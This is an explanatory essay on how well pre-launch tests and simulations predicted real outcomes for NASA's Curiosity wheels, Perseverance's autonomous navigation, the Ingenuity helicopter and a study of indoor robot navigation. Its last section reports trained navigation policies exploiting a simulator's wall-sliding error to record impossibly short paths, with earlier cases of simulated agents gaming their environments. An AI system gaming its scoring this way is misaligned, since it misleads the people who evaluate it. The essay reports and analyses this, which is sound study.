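Curiosity, an 899-kilogram NASA rover, landed on Mars in August 2012. JPL had designed its six aluminium wheels for loose sand, rocks lying on sand, and flat bedrock, and had tested them before launch. Fourteen months after landing, the mission team found that the ground was tearing holes in the wheels. JPL's engineers later reproduced the damage on Earth and forecast how long the wheels would last, so their predictions from before and after the damage can be compared with what happened on Mars.

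### What the engineers tested before launch

Curiosity landed directly on its wheels, so they had to absorb the impact as well as drive. *The Mobility System Wheel Design for NASA’s Mars Science Laboratory Mission* (Haggart and Waydo, 2008) describes the compromises this required. Each wheel is 50 centimetres across, with raised treads joined by a metal skin 0.75 millimetres thick. That was the thinnest JPL could machine, and it saved weight. NASA had not yet chosen a landing site, so the wheels had to suit all the candidates.

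The engineers drove a prototype that had full-size wheels and suspension but only three-eighths of the rover's mass, so it weighed about as much on Earth as Curiosity would on Mars. It crossed dunes and climbed rocks larger than required. They also put it through more than fifty simulated landings, which dented the wheels and broke the skin in many places. The wheels still drove as well as before, and further driving caused no more breaks.

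The engineers built a single-wheel track to study wear over tens of kilometres. They ran a wheel with several trial coatings over simulated Martian soil and rock for longer than its planned life, then chose a hard anodised finish. Haggart and Waydo concluded that the wheels could survive the landing and still drive for the rest of the mission.

NASA later published an account of the problem, *Premature Wear of the MSL Wheels* (MSL, or Mars Science Laboratory, is the mission's formal name). It explains that the testers had concentrated on landing because they expected it to be the worst case for the wheels. The wheels survived the landing with only a minor crack in one.

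### From a puncture to a rip

On sol 411, in October 2013, images showed a puncture in the left front wheel. The team had expected some wear and was not alarmed. By sol 463, after 4.4 kilometres of driving, the same wheel had a rip larger than any damage seen in testing. The rover driver Matt Heverly, quoted in *Curiosity wheel damage* (Lakdawalla, 2014), called this the worst sol of the mission and said, "This did not match anything we had seen in our tests."

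Not everyone on the mission agreed at first. About a week later, Herkenhoff wrote in *Sol 469-471 Update On Curiosity From USGS Scientist Ken Herkenhoff* that the tears "were expected based on testing" and that the team could drive without restrictions. Engineers had seen cracks in a test rover's wheels before launch, which may have made the new damage look more familiar than it was. In December, with the damage still spreading, the project formed a "tiger team" of 13 specialists to find the cause.

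### Why the skin gave way

A sharp rock alone was not enough to puncture a wheel. On sol 631 the right rear wheel came to rest on a spike of rock that supported the wheel's entire load, and the skin did not break. The rear wheels had no punctures, although they carried about as much weight as the others.

The difference comes from the suspension, whose arms slope down to the front and middle wheels. If one of these wheels catches on a rock while the other five keep driving, its arm forces it down onto the rock. Curiosity's software added to this force by turning all six wheels at the same speed, even though a wheel climbing over a rock has farther to travel than one on flat ground. The rear wheels trail behind their arms, so the arms don't push them down in this way.

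A wheel pushed against a loose rock usually moves it aside or presses it into the sand. But Curiosity had driven into an area of ventifacts, rocks that the wind had carved into points, and many of these were part of the bedrock or cemented to the ground. These rocks couldn't move, so when the other wheels pushed a wheel against one, the wheel's skin gave way. JPL demonstrated this with a sharpened metal spike fixed in the ground. The spike pierced a wheel when the rover drove forwards, but only dented one when the rover drove backwards and the wheel trailed behind its arm.

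Metal fatigue also caused tears. On hard ground without sand, the thin skin flexes repeatedly as the wheel turns and eventually cracks, usually near the tips of the zigzag treads. NASA's investigators found that the rover's normal weight and driving force were enough to start such cracks. Contact with more rocks lengthened the cracks and started new ones at punctures. As the skin failed, the neighbouring treads carried more load and could eventually break too.

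The single-wheel track could not have revealed the punctures. It lacked fidelity because there were no other wheels to push the test wheel, and it left a gap in coverage because its smooth artificial surface had no fixed points to push the wheel against. Correcting only one of these problems might not have been enough. A single wheel under its normal load might have rolled over a fixed spike unharmed, since the rear wheel on sol 631 withstood one. The full prototype had a suspension that could push its wheels down, but the testing still had a gap in coverage because it never accounted for rocks that could not move.

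### Whether the terrain was unknowable

*Premature Wear of the MSL Wheels* concludes that the project did not follow JPL's maxim, "test as you fly, fly as you test". Because the rover moves slowly, the engineers focused on nearly static loads, for which testing one wheel seemed enough. NASA recommends that future projects question such assumptions, agree early on the worst terrain to expect, and build in extra strength where they do not understand the environment.

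The document also quotes a defence from Fuk Li, who directed Mars exploration at JPL. Li said that Martian material is fundamentally unknown and that "if it were all known then we wouldn't need to go there."

Rankin, Patel and colleagues report in *Assessing Mars Curiosity Rover Wheel Damage* that no earlier landing site had shown pointed rocks embedded in the ground. The previous Mars rovers had also suffered no wheel damage. Nobody could have known before launch how common such rocks would be on Curiosity's route. But the earlier rovers' record was weak evidence about Curiosity's wheels, because Curiosity had nearly five times the mass of Spirit or Opportunity and its wheel skin was less than a quarter as thick.

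The engineers could have tested the wheels on sharp rocks without knowing how common such rocks were on Mars. NASA's investigators found that rocks no sharper than natural ventifacts on Earth could puncture the wheels' skin. Before launch, the engineers could have fixed a sharp rock in place for a test, as JPL later did with a metal spike. Not knowing how common the rocks were also doesn't excuse leaving out the push from the other wheels, which comes from the rover's own design. Lakdawalla reports that the engineers understood those forces before launch.

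The right test is easier to identify in hindsight. Even if a test had punctured the wheel, JPL might have kept the design, because a thicker skin would have added weight to a rover that had little to spare. But a puncture in testing would have given the drivers a reason to avoid such ground from the start, and the programmers could have begun work on the wheel-speed software years earlier.

### Testing wheels to destruction

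After the damage appeared, JPL built a rig with a front, middle and rear wheel on real suspension arms, and drove it over surfaces with known densities of rocks until the wheels failed. Jim Erickson, the project manager, gave Lakdawalla these lifetimes in 2014:

| Surface | Distance before a wheel fails |
|---|---|
| Bedrock with many rocks | About 8 km |
| Many rocks, not on bedrock | 13–14 km |
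| Bedrock with few rocks | 30–40 km or more |
| Smooth or sandy, few or no rocks | No limit found |

The figures are deliberately cautious because they are for a rover that isn't steered around rocks. A wheel's life also depends heavily on the route. Suppose that damage adds up in proportion to the distance on each surface, and that a wheel lasts 35 kilometres on bedrock with few rocks. A rover that drove half its distance there and half on the worst surface would wear out a wheel in about 13 kilometres. If the worst surface made up only a tenth of the route, the wheel would last about 26 kilometres. This calculation is the reweighting described in the opening section, except that the drivers could partly choose the weights. Erickson thought the rover could go 30 to 50 kilometres before a wheel failed if the drivers chose the terrain carefully.

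### Changes to the driving and the software

The drivers began to steer around pointed rocks and look for sandy routes. For a time they kept most drives under 30 metres, because they could not reliably spot dangerous rocks farther away. They also restricted the rover's autonomous navigation from sol 516 and did not allow it on all types of terrain again until sol 1781, more than three years later. Driving backwards protected the front and middle wheels, but the rover had to turn around before and after each drive. Further tests showed that the extra wear from turning cancelled out the benefit, so the team now drives backwards only on difficult ground with an easy place to turn.

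The new software, called traction control, estimates the angle at which each wheel meets the ground and adjusts the wheels' speeds so they stop working against each other. In tests on Earth it reduced the load on the leading wheels by 20% and on the middle wheels by 11%, according to AmericaSpace's *‘No More Wheelies’ Software Gives Curiosity Better Traction on Different Rocks* (2017). JPL sent it to the rover in March 2017 after 18 months of testing, and Curiosity has used it for nearly all its driving since.

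Wheel wear on Mars slowed, but it is hard to tell how much the software helped. Rankin and colleagues say that easier terrain may also explain the improvement. The timing suggests that the software was not the main cause at first, because the damage curves changed at about 11 kilometres, when the rover reached the softer rock of Mount Sharp, and the software did not arrive until 16 kilometres. Rankin and colleagues consider avoiding hazards the most effective of the measures.

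### How the wear forecasts turned out

JPL also used the tests to predict when the treads would break. Each wheel has 19 treads, and a test wheel with three broken ones had used up about 60% of its life. *Rimmed Wheel Performance on the Mars Science Laboratory Scarecrow Rover*, by Graser, McGill and colleagues, reports the predictions from an October 2016 plan. Rankin and colleagues give other predictions and describe the state of the wheels in August 2021.

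| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Three broken treads on one wheel by 16 km | Two at 16 km, both on the left middle wheel |
| Third break on a wheel 3.6 km after the first | 9.2 km after the first |
| 14 broken treads on one wheel by 24 km | Three on the worst wheel at 26.3 km |
| All 19 treads broken on one wheel by the end of 2020 | Three on the worst wheel in August 2021 |

The first forecast was close, but the others were far too pessimistic. The predicted distance between the first and third breaks was too short by a factor of 2.6, and the predicted number of broken treads was too high by a factor of more than four. The test wheels had run over artificial terrain with no driver to avoid the rocks, while Curiosity's drivers were getting better at avoiding them. By December 2019, the team had pushed back its most cautious estimate of when one wheel would lose all 19 treads to after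 2024.

The tests did somewhat better at predicting how much damage a wheel could take. On average, a test wheel had 3,200 millimetres of cracks when its third tread broke. Curiosity's left middle wheel had 2,950 millimetres in August 2021, soon after its third break. But the left front wheel had 3,341 millimetres and no broken treads, so crack length was only a rough guide to when treads would break.

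The team also tried to forecast wear by rating each type of ground from 1 to 10 for the damage it would do. After about 11 kilometres, the wheels consistently wore more slowly than the ratings predicted. The team lowered several ratings and tried another classification in 2019, but the new classification was no more accurate, and the team eventually stopped using the ratings for forecasts. Rankin and colleagues think the drivers were avoiding the sharp embedded rocks so well that most of the remaining wear came from pebbles and the occasional unavoidable rock, on any type of ground. The ratings assumed that a given type of ground would always do about the same damage, but it did less once the drivers steered around its worst rocks.

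### The wheels today

In June 2022 JPL found a fifth broken tread on the left middle wheel (Behind the Black, *A major update from Curiosity’s science team*) and went back to inspecting the wheels every 500 metres instead of every kilometre. A search found no later official count. Images from March 2026 in PetaPixel's *There’s an Even Larger Hole in the Wheel of NASA’s Mars Curiosity* (2026) show larger holes and collapsed sections. In November, David's *Curiosity Mars Rover* (2026) reported on footage in which a piece of metal appears to fall off a wheel.

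Curiosity is still driving. According to Thompson (2026), in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4954–4960*, it had covered more than 37 kilometres by July 2026, beyond the mission's original goal of at least 20. That distance is within the range of 30 to 50 kilometres that Erickson gave in 2014, and no wheel has failed yet. In 2025 JPL said in *Marking 13 Years on Mars, NASA’s Curiosity Picks Up New Skills* that the wheels had years of travel left.

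If a wheel loses most of its treads, loose metal could damage the cable to its motor. JPL's fallback is to tear off the inner two-thirds of the wheel against a fixed rock and drive on the remaining rim. In 2018, Graser and colleagues drove Scarecrow, a JPL test rover, on such rims. Even with three cut-down wheels, the rover slipped only slightly more on a stone slope, and they concluded that Curiosity could drive this way indefinitely if it could shed the damaged sections safely. On sand, the cut-down wheels slipped more and sank one or two centimetres deeper, but the results varied so much between trials that Graser and colleagues left out the detailed measurements.

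## How Perseverance and Ingenuity performed on Mars compared with their tests

Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater on 18 February 2021, carrying a small helicopter called Ingenuity. The rover is mechanically almost the same as Curiosity, apart from improved wheels, but it does most of its own steering. JPL has published both simulated success rates for the steering software and a detailed record of the rover's drives, so we can compare its performance in tests and on Mars more closely than we can for the earlier rovers.

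### How the rover picks a path

People on Earth set waypoints for Perseverance and mark areas it must avoid. Between waypoints, a program called Enhanced Autonomous Navigation (ENav) chooses the route. McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2020), in *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation*, and Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2022), in *MLNav*, describe how it works:

1. At the start of each step of about a metre, two cameras photograph the ground ahead. A second computer compares the two images to calculate distances, and ENav adds the results to a map of ground heights.
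2. The second computer also compares the new images with the previous ones to measure how far the rover has really moved. This is called visual odometry, and it reveals wheel slip.
3. ENav generates 1,694 candidate paths. Each consists of one of 14 turns on the spot, then one of 11 three-metre arcs, then another of 11. It ranks them by the estimated time to reach the goal, with a penalty for rough ground.
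4. Starting with the top-ranked path, ENav checks whether the rover would be safe at points 25 centimetres apart.
5. Once ENav has found a safe path and run a minimum number of checks, normally 275, it takes the best of the safe paths it has checked. If no path passes, the rover stops and waits for instructions.

The safety check in step 4 is called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE). For each wheel, it finds the highest and lowest ground in a box on the map that covers everywhere the wheel might end up. From these heights it calculates the steepest tilt, the most extreme suspension angles and the smallest gap between the rover's belly and the ground that could occur. The path fails if any of these is outside its limit. The boxes are larger on slopes and farther along the path, because slip makes the rover's position there less certain.

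Curiosity's older software treats the rover as a disk wide enough to cover its body whichever way it faces. McHenry and colleagues found that this made it almost impossible to find a 100-metre path where rocks covered 15% of the ground. Some candidate landing sites for Perseverance had areas with 10 to 15% rock cover. Perseverance's ACE algorithm can approve a path on which a rock passes between the wheels.

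ACE always assumes the worst case, a deliberate choice according to *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018). If the map and the slip estimate are right, any path ACE accepts is safe, but it may reject paths that a human driver would take. JPL could therefore expect ENav to fail mostly by stopping when it didn't need to.

### Simulated drives and hardware trials

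JPL built a simulator to test ENav that can run many drives in parallel (Toupet, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2020). The simulator generates terrain like that of the candidate landing sites, produces the images the rover's cameras would take, runs ENav on them and moves a simulated rover whose wheels slip. A drive succeeds if the rover reaches its goal in time without running out of safe paths or breaking a safety limit.

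Daftry and colleagues used this simulator to test a proposed improvement to ENav, and they also report how the standard version performed on 1,500 generated terrains. They classed terrain as benign if it sloped less than 15 degrees and rocks covered no more than 7% of it, and as complex otherwise. They then reconstructed the terrain of two real drives from Perseverance's images and ran ENav on it in the simulator.

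| | Benign, generated | Complex, generated | Rebuilt from sol 122 | Rebuilt from sol 178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 69.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Extra distance over a straight line | 4.4% | 25.4% | 3.1% | 0.13% |
| Safety checks per planning cycle | 275 | 377 | 284 | 271 |
| Cycles that went over the usual number of checks | 5.3% | 20% | 8.3% | 5.6% |

Every failure was a timeout or a failure to find a path, and none broke a safety limit. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) reports 780 trials on complex terrain, enough to measure a success rate near 70% to within about three percentage points, so sampling error is not a serious problem.

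Perseverance had completed both real drives, so the simulator gave the right result for each. Navigating the rebuilt ground also took about as much computation as navigating the benign generated terrain, which suggests that the generated terrain was realistic. But this was an easy test of the simulator, because both drives were on benign ground, where ENav practically always succeeded in simulation. The reruns also used simulated wheels, so they could not show whether real wheels slip as the simulator assumes.

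JPL also tested the software on a real rover in its Mars Yard, an outdoor area with rocks and sand. One developer thought the obstacles there were overdone until Perseverance reached a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*. The rover crossed the field, which is about half a kilometre wide, in roughly a third of the time earlier rovers would have needed. Testing on obstacles that seem too hard is useful when the difficulty of the real terrain is unknown.

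### The first 562 sols

By October 2022 Perseverance had driven 13.2 kilometres. Verma, Maimone and colleagues report in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* that the rover evaluated the terrain autonomously for 88% of that distance. It chose its own path for 75.6% of the total distance. For another 11.4% it mapped the ground but followed a path that people had chosen, and for 1% it could stop for a hazard but not steer around it.

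The team planned 169 drives. Of these, 148 succeeded, 15 ended in unexpected faults, and six never began because of problems unrelated to driving. The success rate was 88%, or 91% excluding the six that never began.

The Mars figure lies between the simulated rates of 100% and 69.9%, and matches what the simulator would predict if about 30% of the drives had been on complex terrain. But the simulated and Mars rates measure different things. In the simulator, a drive fails if it runs out of time or finds no safe path. On Mars, autonomous drives are usually left to run until their time is up, and Verma and colleagues generally count a stop for lack of a safe path as acceptable too. The Mars figure also includes drives that people steered. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), an account of the journal paper in which JPL describes ENav's performance,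 gives distances and records but no simulated rate for comparison.

The causes of the faults are more informative than the overall rate.

| What stopped the drive | Drives |
|---|---|
| Software received inconsistent commands or results | 4 |
| Software error that made the computer reboot | 1 |
| Too much wheel slip on sand | 3 |
| Motor timeout during a turn on sand | 1 |
| Visual odometry failures on sand | 1 |
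| Suspension angle, tilt or heading outside its limit | 4 |
| No safe path found | 1 |

ENav failed in two ways in simulation, and one of them, failing to find a path, accounts for only one unexpected fault. At least five happened on sand, and another five were software faults. Several of the software faults came from a bug the team knew about, which had a low chance of appearing on any one drive. A simulator built to test path planning does not run most of the rover's other software, so it could have predicted ENav's performance accurately and still missed the software faults.

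Before launch, JPL also set a target for driving distance. McHenry and colleagues describe a reference mission in which the rover drives 12 kilometres in 85 sols, or 141 metres per sol. Curiosity's median at the time was about 28 metres per sol. Verma, Maimone and colleagues report in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* that Perseverance's autonomous drives had averaged 130 metres by late 2024. The multiplicative error is only 1.1, but the result depends partly on the team's choice of routes, because they could pick ones that suited the software.

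### How JPL extended the rover's autonomy

JPL handed steering over to the software gradually. People supervised navigation closely for the first 64 sols. On sol 122 the team gave ENav a final commissioning test, a 30-metre drive to a goal behind a rock, so the rover could not drive straight to it. Later, among the sand ripples of an area called Séítah, the drivers chose the path themselves and had the software only map the ground. This let the engineers examine its maps of unfamiliar terrain without relying on them.

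JPL released full autonomy for long routine drives only after these trials. The first such drives, 15 in all, took Perseverance two kilometres back over ground it had already crossed. The rover then had to reach an ancient river delta on the far side of Séítah. The direct route was 2.4 kilometres long but crossed the ripples, and the team had no statistics on how ENav performed in dense sand, so they chose a route of nearly five kilometres over mostly benign ground. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues report in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* that the rover drove it in 31 sols, with 94.8% of the distance autonomous.

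This is staged deployment, which driverless-car companies also use. It kept the rover on ground where there was some evidence that the software would work, so the early record mostly covers such ground and was a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere in the crater. People still had to mark sand traps on the map, because ENav analyses only the shape of the terrain and cannot tell firm ground from loose ground.

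### Faults that appeared on Mars

On sol 390, during the drive to the delta, Perseverance's computer rebooted. A request to save the rover's position and orientation to a file had reached a program that had no instruction for handling it at that moment. This was a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in a particular order. The rover lost four days of driving. The engineers then stopped requesting that file, which duplicated other data.

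One of JPL's tools for finding software errors is SSim, a simulator that runs the rover's flight software on ordinary computers. Engineers fed it random commands and found tens of fatal bugs before they could occur on Mars. But JPL designed SSim to be deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result. This is convenient for checking a day's plan but probably makes it harder to find errors that depend on timing.

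On sol 306, the drill could not put a bit containing a rock sample back into its holder. Images showed pebbles around the holder, and the team suspected they had fallen out of the bit when the drill rotated it. When the drill repeated the motion in front of a camera, a pebble came out. The drill now makes this rotation well away from the holder, and the rover checks for jams before moving the holder at full speed.

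Testing had not settled how much force Perseverance's drill should start with, and this became a problem on the softer rocks at the delta. The drill adjusts its force to the rock, but from sol 452 its default starting level fractured some of the rocks it was grinding. The team switched to a gentler level that the software already offered, and the next attempts worked. Another fault had already appeared in tests during development, when the two prongs that steady the drill sometimes slid across the rock. They also slid on Mars, so the team introduced stricter rules for choosing targets.

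Even an earlier success at the same place did not reliably predict a later one. On sol 548 Perseverance tried to cross a sand ripple that it had crossed four months earlier with much less slip. The slip reached 65.5%, above the limit of 60%, and the drive stopped after 20 metres of a planned 200. A second attempt with a higher limit also failed, but the rover got across on the third, when slip peaked at 78%. Verma and colleagues call the difference surprising and do not explain it. The rover's drivers relied on their experience of slippery ground from previous missions rather than on the earlier crossing.

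Later faults came from a combination of terrain and hardware. On sols 896 and 897, wheels jammed while steering against mostly buried, immovable rocks, similar to those that punctured Curiosity's wheels. Some jams made the brakes close while a motor was still turning, which can damage both. Curiosity rarely had this problem. Perseverance has fewer brake circuits, so two motors share one, and a jammed motor's brake could not close until its partner had stopped. Within 156 sols, one motor had three of the five such brake closures allowed in its lifetime. JPL fixed the problem by changing nine settings, but the changes later caused false alarms about high motor current.

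### Steeper and rockier ground

The first long stretch of ground that ENav could not handle began on sol 1096, in March 2024. Drives kept ending because the software found no safe path, so for two months people planned every drive, and the average distance fell to 43 metres. As in the simulations, complex terrain was harder and the rover stopped safely. But the simulated success rate of about 70% on complex terrain was far too high for this stretch, because "complex" covered everything from slightly too rocky to be benign to nearly impassable, and much of the ground here was at the difficult end.

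Part of the difficulty was that, when the rover landed, ENav was set to reject any path that would tilt it by more than 16 degrees. According to *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, JPL had based this limit on the worst performance of its test rover Scarecrow in pure sand dunes. The limit allowed almost all driving on the crater floor for three years, but it was too strict for firm slopes. The team raised it to 20 degrees, and then to 24 after thousands more simulated drives.

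The simulations predicted that driving would remain safe and successful. After the second change, Verma and colleagues recorded no more stops for lack of a path, but four of five drives between sols 1251 and 1264 ended early because the wheels slipped on loose, steep sand. Raising the limit had solved the first problem, but the simulations had apparently not represented slip well enough. JPL then gave ENav several slip models so that the team could pick one to match recent measurements on the local ground.

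People also misjudged terrain from images. They expected an area of boulders west of a site called Emerald Lake to be hard for ENav, but it was fairly simple. They expected a slope called Summerland Trail to be easy, because it looked like ground that both Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. But the wheels got very little grip, and Perseverance reached the top only after its drivers tried going backwards and across the slope, and moved to a rockier side of the hill.

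### Ingenuity's 72 flights

A rover that slips too much can stop and wait for help, but a helicopter has to land. JPL designed Ingenuity for up to five flights in 30 days over flat, pebbly ground. Its navigation software tracked pebbles and other features across images from a downward-facing camera and used their movement to estimate the helicopter's speed.

Ingenuity flew for almost three years. By October 2022 it had covered 7.3 kilometres in 32 flights and survived a winter that was not part of its 30-day plan. Dust on its solar panel and reduced sunlight caused it to lose power at night, which reset its clock, so it no longer woke when Perseverance was due to contact it. Engineers worked out when it would have enough charge to wake and programmed the rover to contact it then.

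Ingenuity crashed on its 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, among steep sand ripples with few visible features. JPL's accident investigation, published that December, concluded that about 20 seconds after take-off the navigation system could not find enough features to track. The helicopter probably landed on the side of a ripple while moving sideways too fast. It tipped over so suddenly that its rotor blades broke.

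Ingenuity's 71st flight ended in an emergency landing, so JPL planned the 72nd as a short vertical hop to find out where the helicopter was. But none of the first 71 flights had ended in a crash. If those flights had been independent trials under the same conditions as the 72nd, they would have put an upper limit of about 4% on the risk of a crash on that flight.

The 71 flights were good evidence about the rotors, motors and electronics, which had to work on every flight, whatever the ground looked like, and had lasted far longer than planned. But only flights over bland sand could show whether the camera would work there. If there had been three such flights, all without a crash, the upper limit on the chance of a crash over bland sand would be 63%, and the other 68 flights would do little to lower it. The record also became less relevant in one way as it grew, because Ingenuity followed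 the rover's route away from the ground it was designed for.

Perseverance had similar trouble ten months later, but it was only delayed by a few days, whereas the helicopter was destroyed. Visual odometry failed 34 times on a featureless 75-metre stretch near the crater rim. Maimone and colleagues report that it had worked 99.83% of the time over the whole mission, and that this stretch produced 42% of all its failures. The rover stopped on the first two drives. For the third, the drivers required only one successful measurement every 20 metres, because the ground was firm and the rover's designers had calculated that it could free itself even after spinning its wheels for that distance.

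JPL has since flown drones over Death Valley and the Dumont Dunes in the Mojave Desert to test navigation software for future Mars aircraft. Mars Daily reports that the dunes provided a second kind of ground with few features, so engineers could compare how the software performed over different sand patterns.

### Two drives planned by Claude

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes planned with Anthropic's model Claude. The model used orbital images to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a path with waypoints, which rover drivers normally do. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reports that before the drives, engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 variables in its telemetry (the data a spacecraft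 reports about itself).

This check was meant to ensure that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. This kind of simulation can detect a command that the software would reject or a drive that would take too long. If it includes a map of the terrain, it can also detect a route that crosses a mapped obstacle or a slope that is too steep. It cannot detect a rock that is missing from the map, or sand that is looser than in the model. The best orbital images of Mars show details down to about 25 centimetres, so some rocks that could affect a wheel are too small to see.

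The number of variables measures how closely the engineers examined the simulated rover, not how many situations they tested it in. For instance, the check would probably have passed the drive on sol 548 if the model had included as much slip as the rover had on the same ripple four months earlier.

Both drives covered about the intended distance, which is evidence that a language model can produce a usable route but says very little about how often it will. Two successes in two attempts are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 78%. It would also be hard to tell how much the waypoints contributed, because Perseverance can usually steer around hazards between them. A fairer test would compare many routes from Claude with routes planned by human drivers over the same ground, and count how often the rover had to depart from each.

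### Developments in 2026

Uncertainty about its position now limits how far Perseverance can drive more than obstacles do. The uncertainty grows as the rover drives, so ENav has to keep it farther away from areas that people have marked as dangerous, until no path is left. JPL's remedy is for the rover to photograph its surroundings and match them to an orbital map, which reduces the uncertainty to a metre or two.

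JPL also introduced the matching software in stages. In 2023 it first ran the software on its own, then on old data for which it knew the correct results. The software uses a fast commercial processor that the rover carried to communicate with Ingenuity. The processor's memory has no protection against radiation, and by 2025 engineers had found at least 46 memory cells that could not reliably hold a value. They noticed the problem because repeated runs on identical data gave slightly different positions, less than a millimetre apart. The software now avoids the faulty cells, and the rover accepts a position only if two runs agree.

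On 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre autonomous drive, Perseverance located itself this way for the first time. The first run failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave matching results. A second test two weeks later needed only two runs.

Testing on Earth had meanwhile become harder. JPL had removed some of the motors from its full-size test rover to check whether they would last for 100 kilometres, five times the distance in the original design. The motors passed, but the test rover could not drive normally without them. So when JPL installed new driving software on Perseverance in August 2025, it left some of the new features switched off until engineers could finish testing them. Perseverance has since driven more than the length of a marathon, according to IFLScience's *Perseverance Just Completed a Marathon on Mars*.

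## Whether simulated rankings of indoor navigation hold on a real robot

JPL recreated the terrain of two Mars drives in a simulator to see whether its steering software would succeed again. Indoor robotics researchers can make the same comparison far more easily, because they can scan a room in ten minutes and then run a robot through it for days. They also usually have several programs to compare. Many of their competitions take place entirely in simulation, so it matters whether the winning program would also win on a real robot.

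Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested this for Habitat, the simulator used in a public navigation competition in 2019.

### Nine programs in a room and its copy

The researchers set up tall cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory, in three arrangements of increasing difficulty. They scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. The robot, a small wheeled LoCoBot, had to reach a point specified only by its distance and direction. At each step it could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 200 steps.

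The nine navigation programs, or policies, had learned by trial and error in scans of other buildings, for 500 million steps each. They differed in their input (colour images, measured depth or depth estimated from colour) and in the simulator's settings during training. Each program made the same five trips three times in each arrangement, in both the real room and its simulated copy, for a total of 810 runs. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

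Besides success, the researchers scored path efficiency. A failed run scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken.

### The Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient

To measure how well the copy predicted the room, Kadian and colleagues introduced the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC). It is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the programs' simulated and real scores:

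SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

Here sᵢ is program i's score in simulation, rᵢ is its score on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over the programs. A value of 1 means the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. If the value is negative, programs that do better in simulation tend to do worse on the robot. Four invented programs show how the calculation works.

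| Program | Simulated success | Real success | Simulated minus average | Real minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 60% | 40% | −15 | −10 | 150 |
| X | 70% | 30% | −5 | −20 | 100 |
| Y | 80% | 60% | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Z | 90% | 70% | 15 | 20 | 300 |

The products add up to 600. The squared differences add up to 500 for simulation and 1,000 for reality, so the SRCC is 600 / √(500 × 1,000), or 0.85. That is a high correlation, yet the simulator puts W and X in the wrong order and overstates every success rate by 20 to 40 percentage points. The coefficient doesn't measure the overstatement, and would still be 0.85 if all four real success rates were half as high.

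Roboticists still use the measure. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of the differences between simulation and reality, lists it first among the ways to assess a simulator. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) applies the same formula to a set of simulated objects instead of a set of programs.

### Shortcuts along simulated walls

Under the competition's settings, the SRCC for success was only 0.18. All but one of the programs succeeded on nearly every simulated run, while their real success rates varied widely. The low correlation is probably due in part to how little the simulated scores differed. Path efficiency predicted better, with an SRCC of 0.603, but the simulator still put 9 of the 36 pairs of programs in the wrong order.

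Kadian and colleagues traced much of the problem to simulated robots sliding along walls when they hit them. A real LoCoBot stops when its bump sensor touches something, but many simulators and video games allow sliding because it makes movement smoother for human players. Habitat measured the distance travelled in each step as a straight line between the robot's starting and ending positions, and near a corner that line could pass through the wall. A program that steered into obstacles could therefore record a path shorter than any real route.

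Nobody had programmed this trick. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, and over hundreds of millions of steps programs can learn to exploit errors that the simulator's designers never noticed. Kadian and colleagues mention two earlier cases: simulated creatures that evolved to be tall and fall over instead of walking, and players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek that learned to "surf" on top of obstacles. Such exploitation makes a simulator's errors more harmful than their size suggests, because training steers the program towards them.

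The researchers then searched for the settings that gave the highest SRCC. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of motor noise (the random difference between the commanded movement and the robot's actual movement). The best setting had no sliding and no noise.

| | Competition settings (sliding on) | Best settings (sliding off) |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
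| Pairs in the wrong order, by path efficiency | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

The competition had not used motor noise either, so turning off sliding accounted for the whole improvement. Oddly, adding noise did not help, even though real motors are noisy. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their noise model, based on earlier measurements, did not match laboratory conditions.

Turning off sliding also brought the simulated scores closer to the real ones. The programs' average path efficiency was 0.57 in the real room, compared with 0.67 in the simulated copy with sliding and 0.52 without it.

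### Whether tuning overstated the gain

Kadian and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest SRCC for nine programs, then reported the SRCC for the same nine. The highest SRCC among 22 settings is usually partly due to luck, so the figures of 0.844 and 0.875 are probably somewhat too high. A fairer test would choose the settings using some of the programs and report the SRCC for others, preferably in another room.

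I doubt that luck explains most of the gain, though.

The change that gave the highest correlation removed a known fault and altered only one of the competition's settings. But nine programs is a small sample. The usual approximate 95% interval is −0.55 to 0.75 for a correlation of 0.18 and 0.41 to 0.97 for one of 0.844.

The researchers also ran the nine programs in scans of other, furnished buildings. From the published averages, the correlation between path efficiency in those scans and in the real laboratory works out at 0.74 with sliding on and 0.24 with it off. Turning sliding off therefore made these scans worse predictors, although it made the simulated copy of the laboratory a better one.

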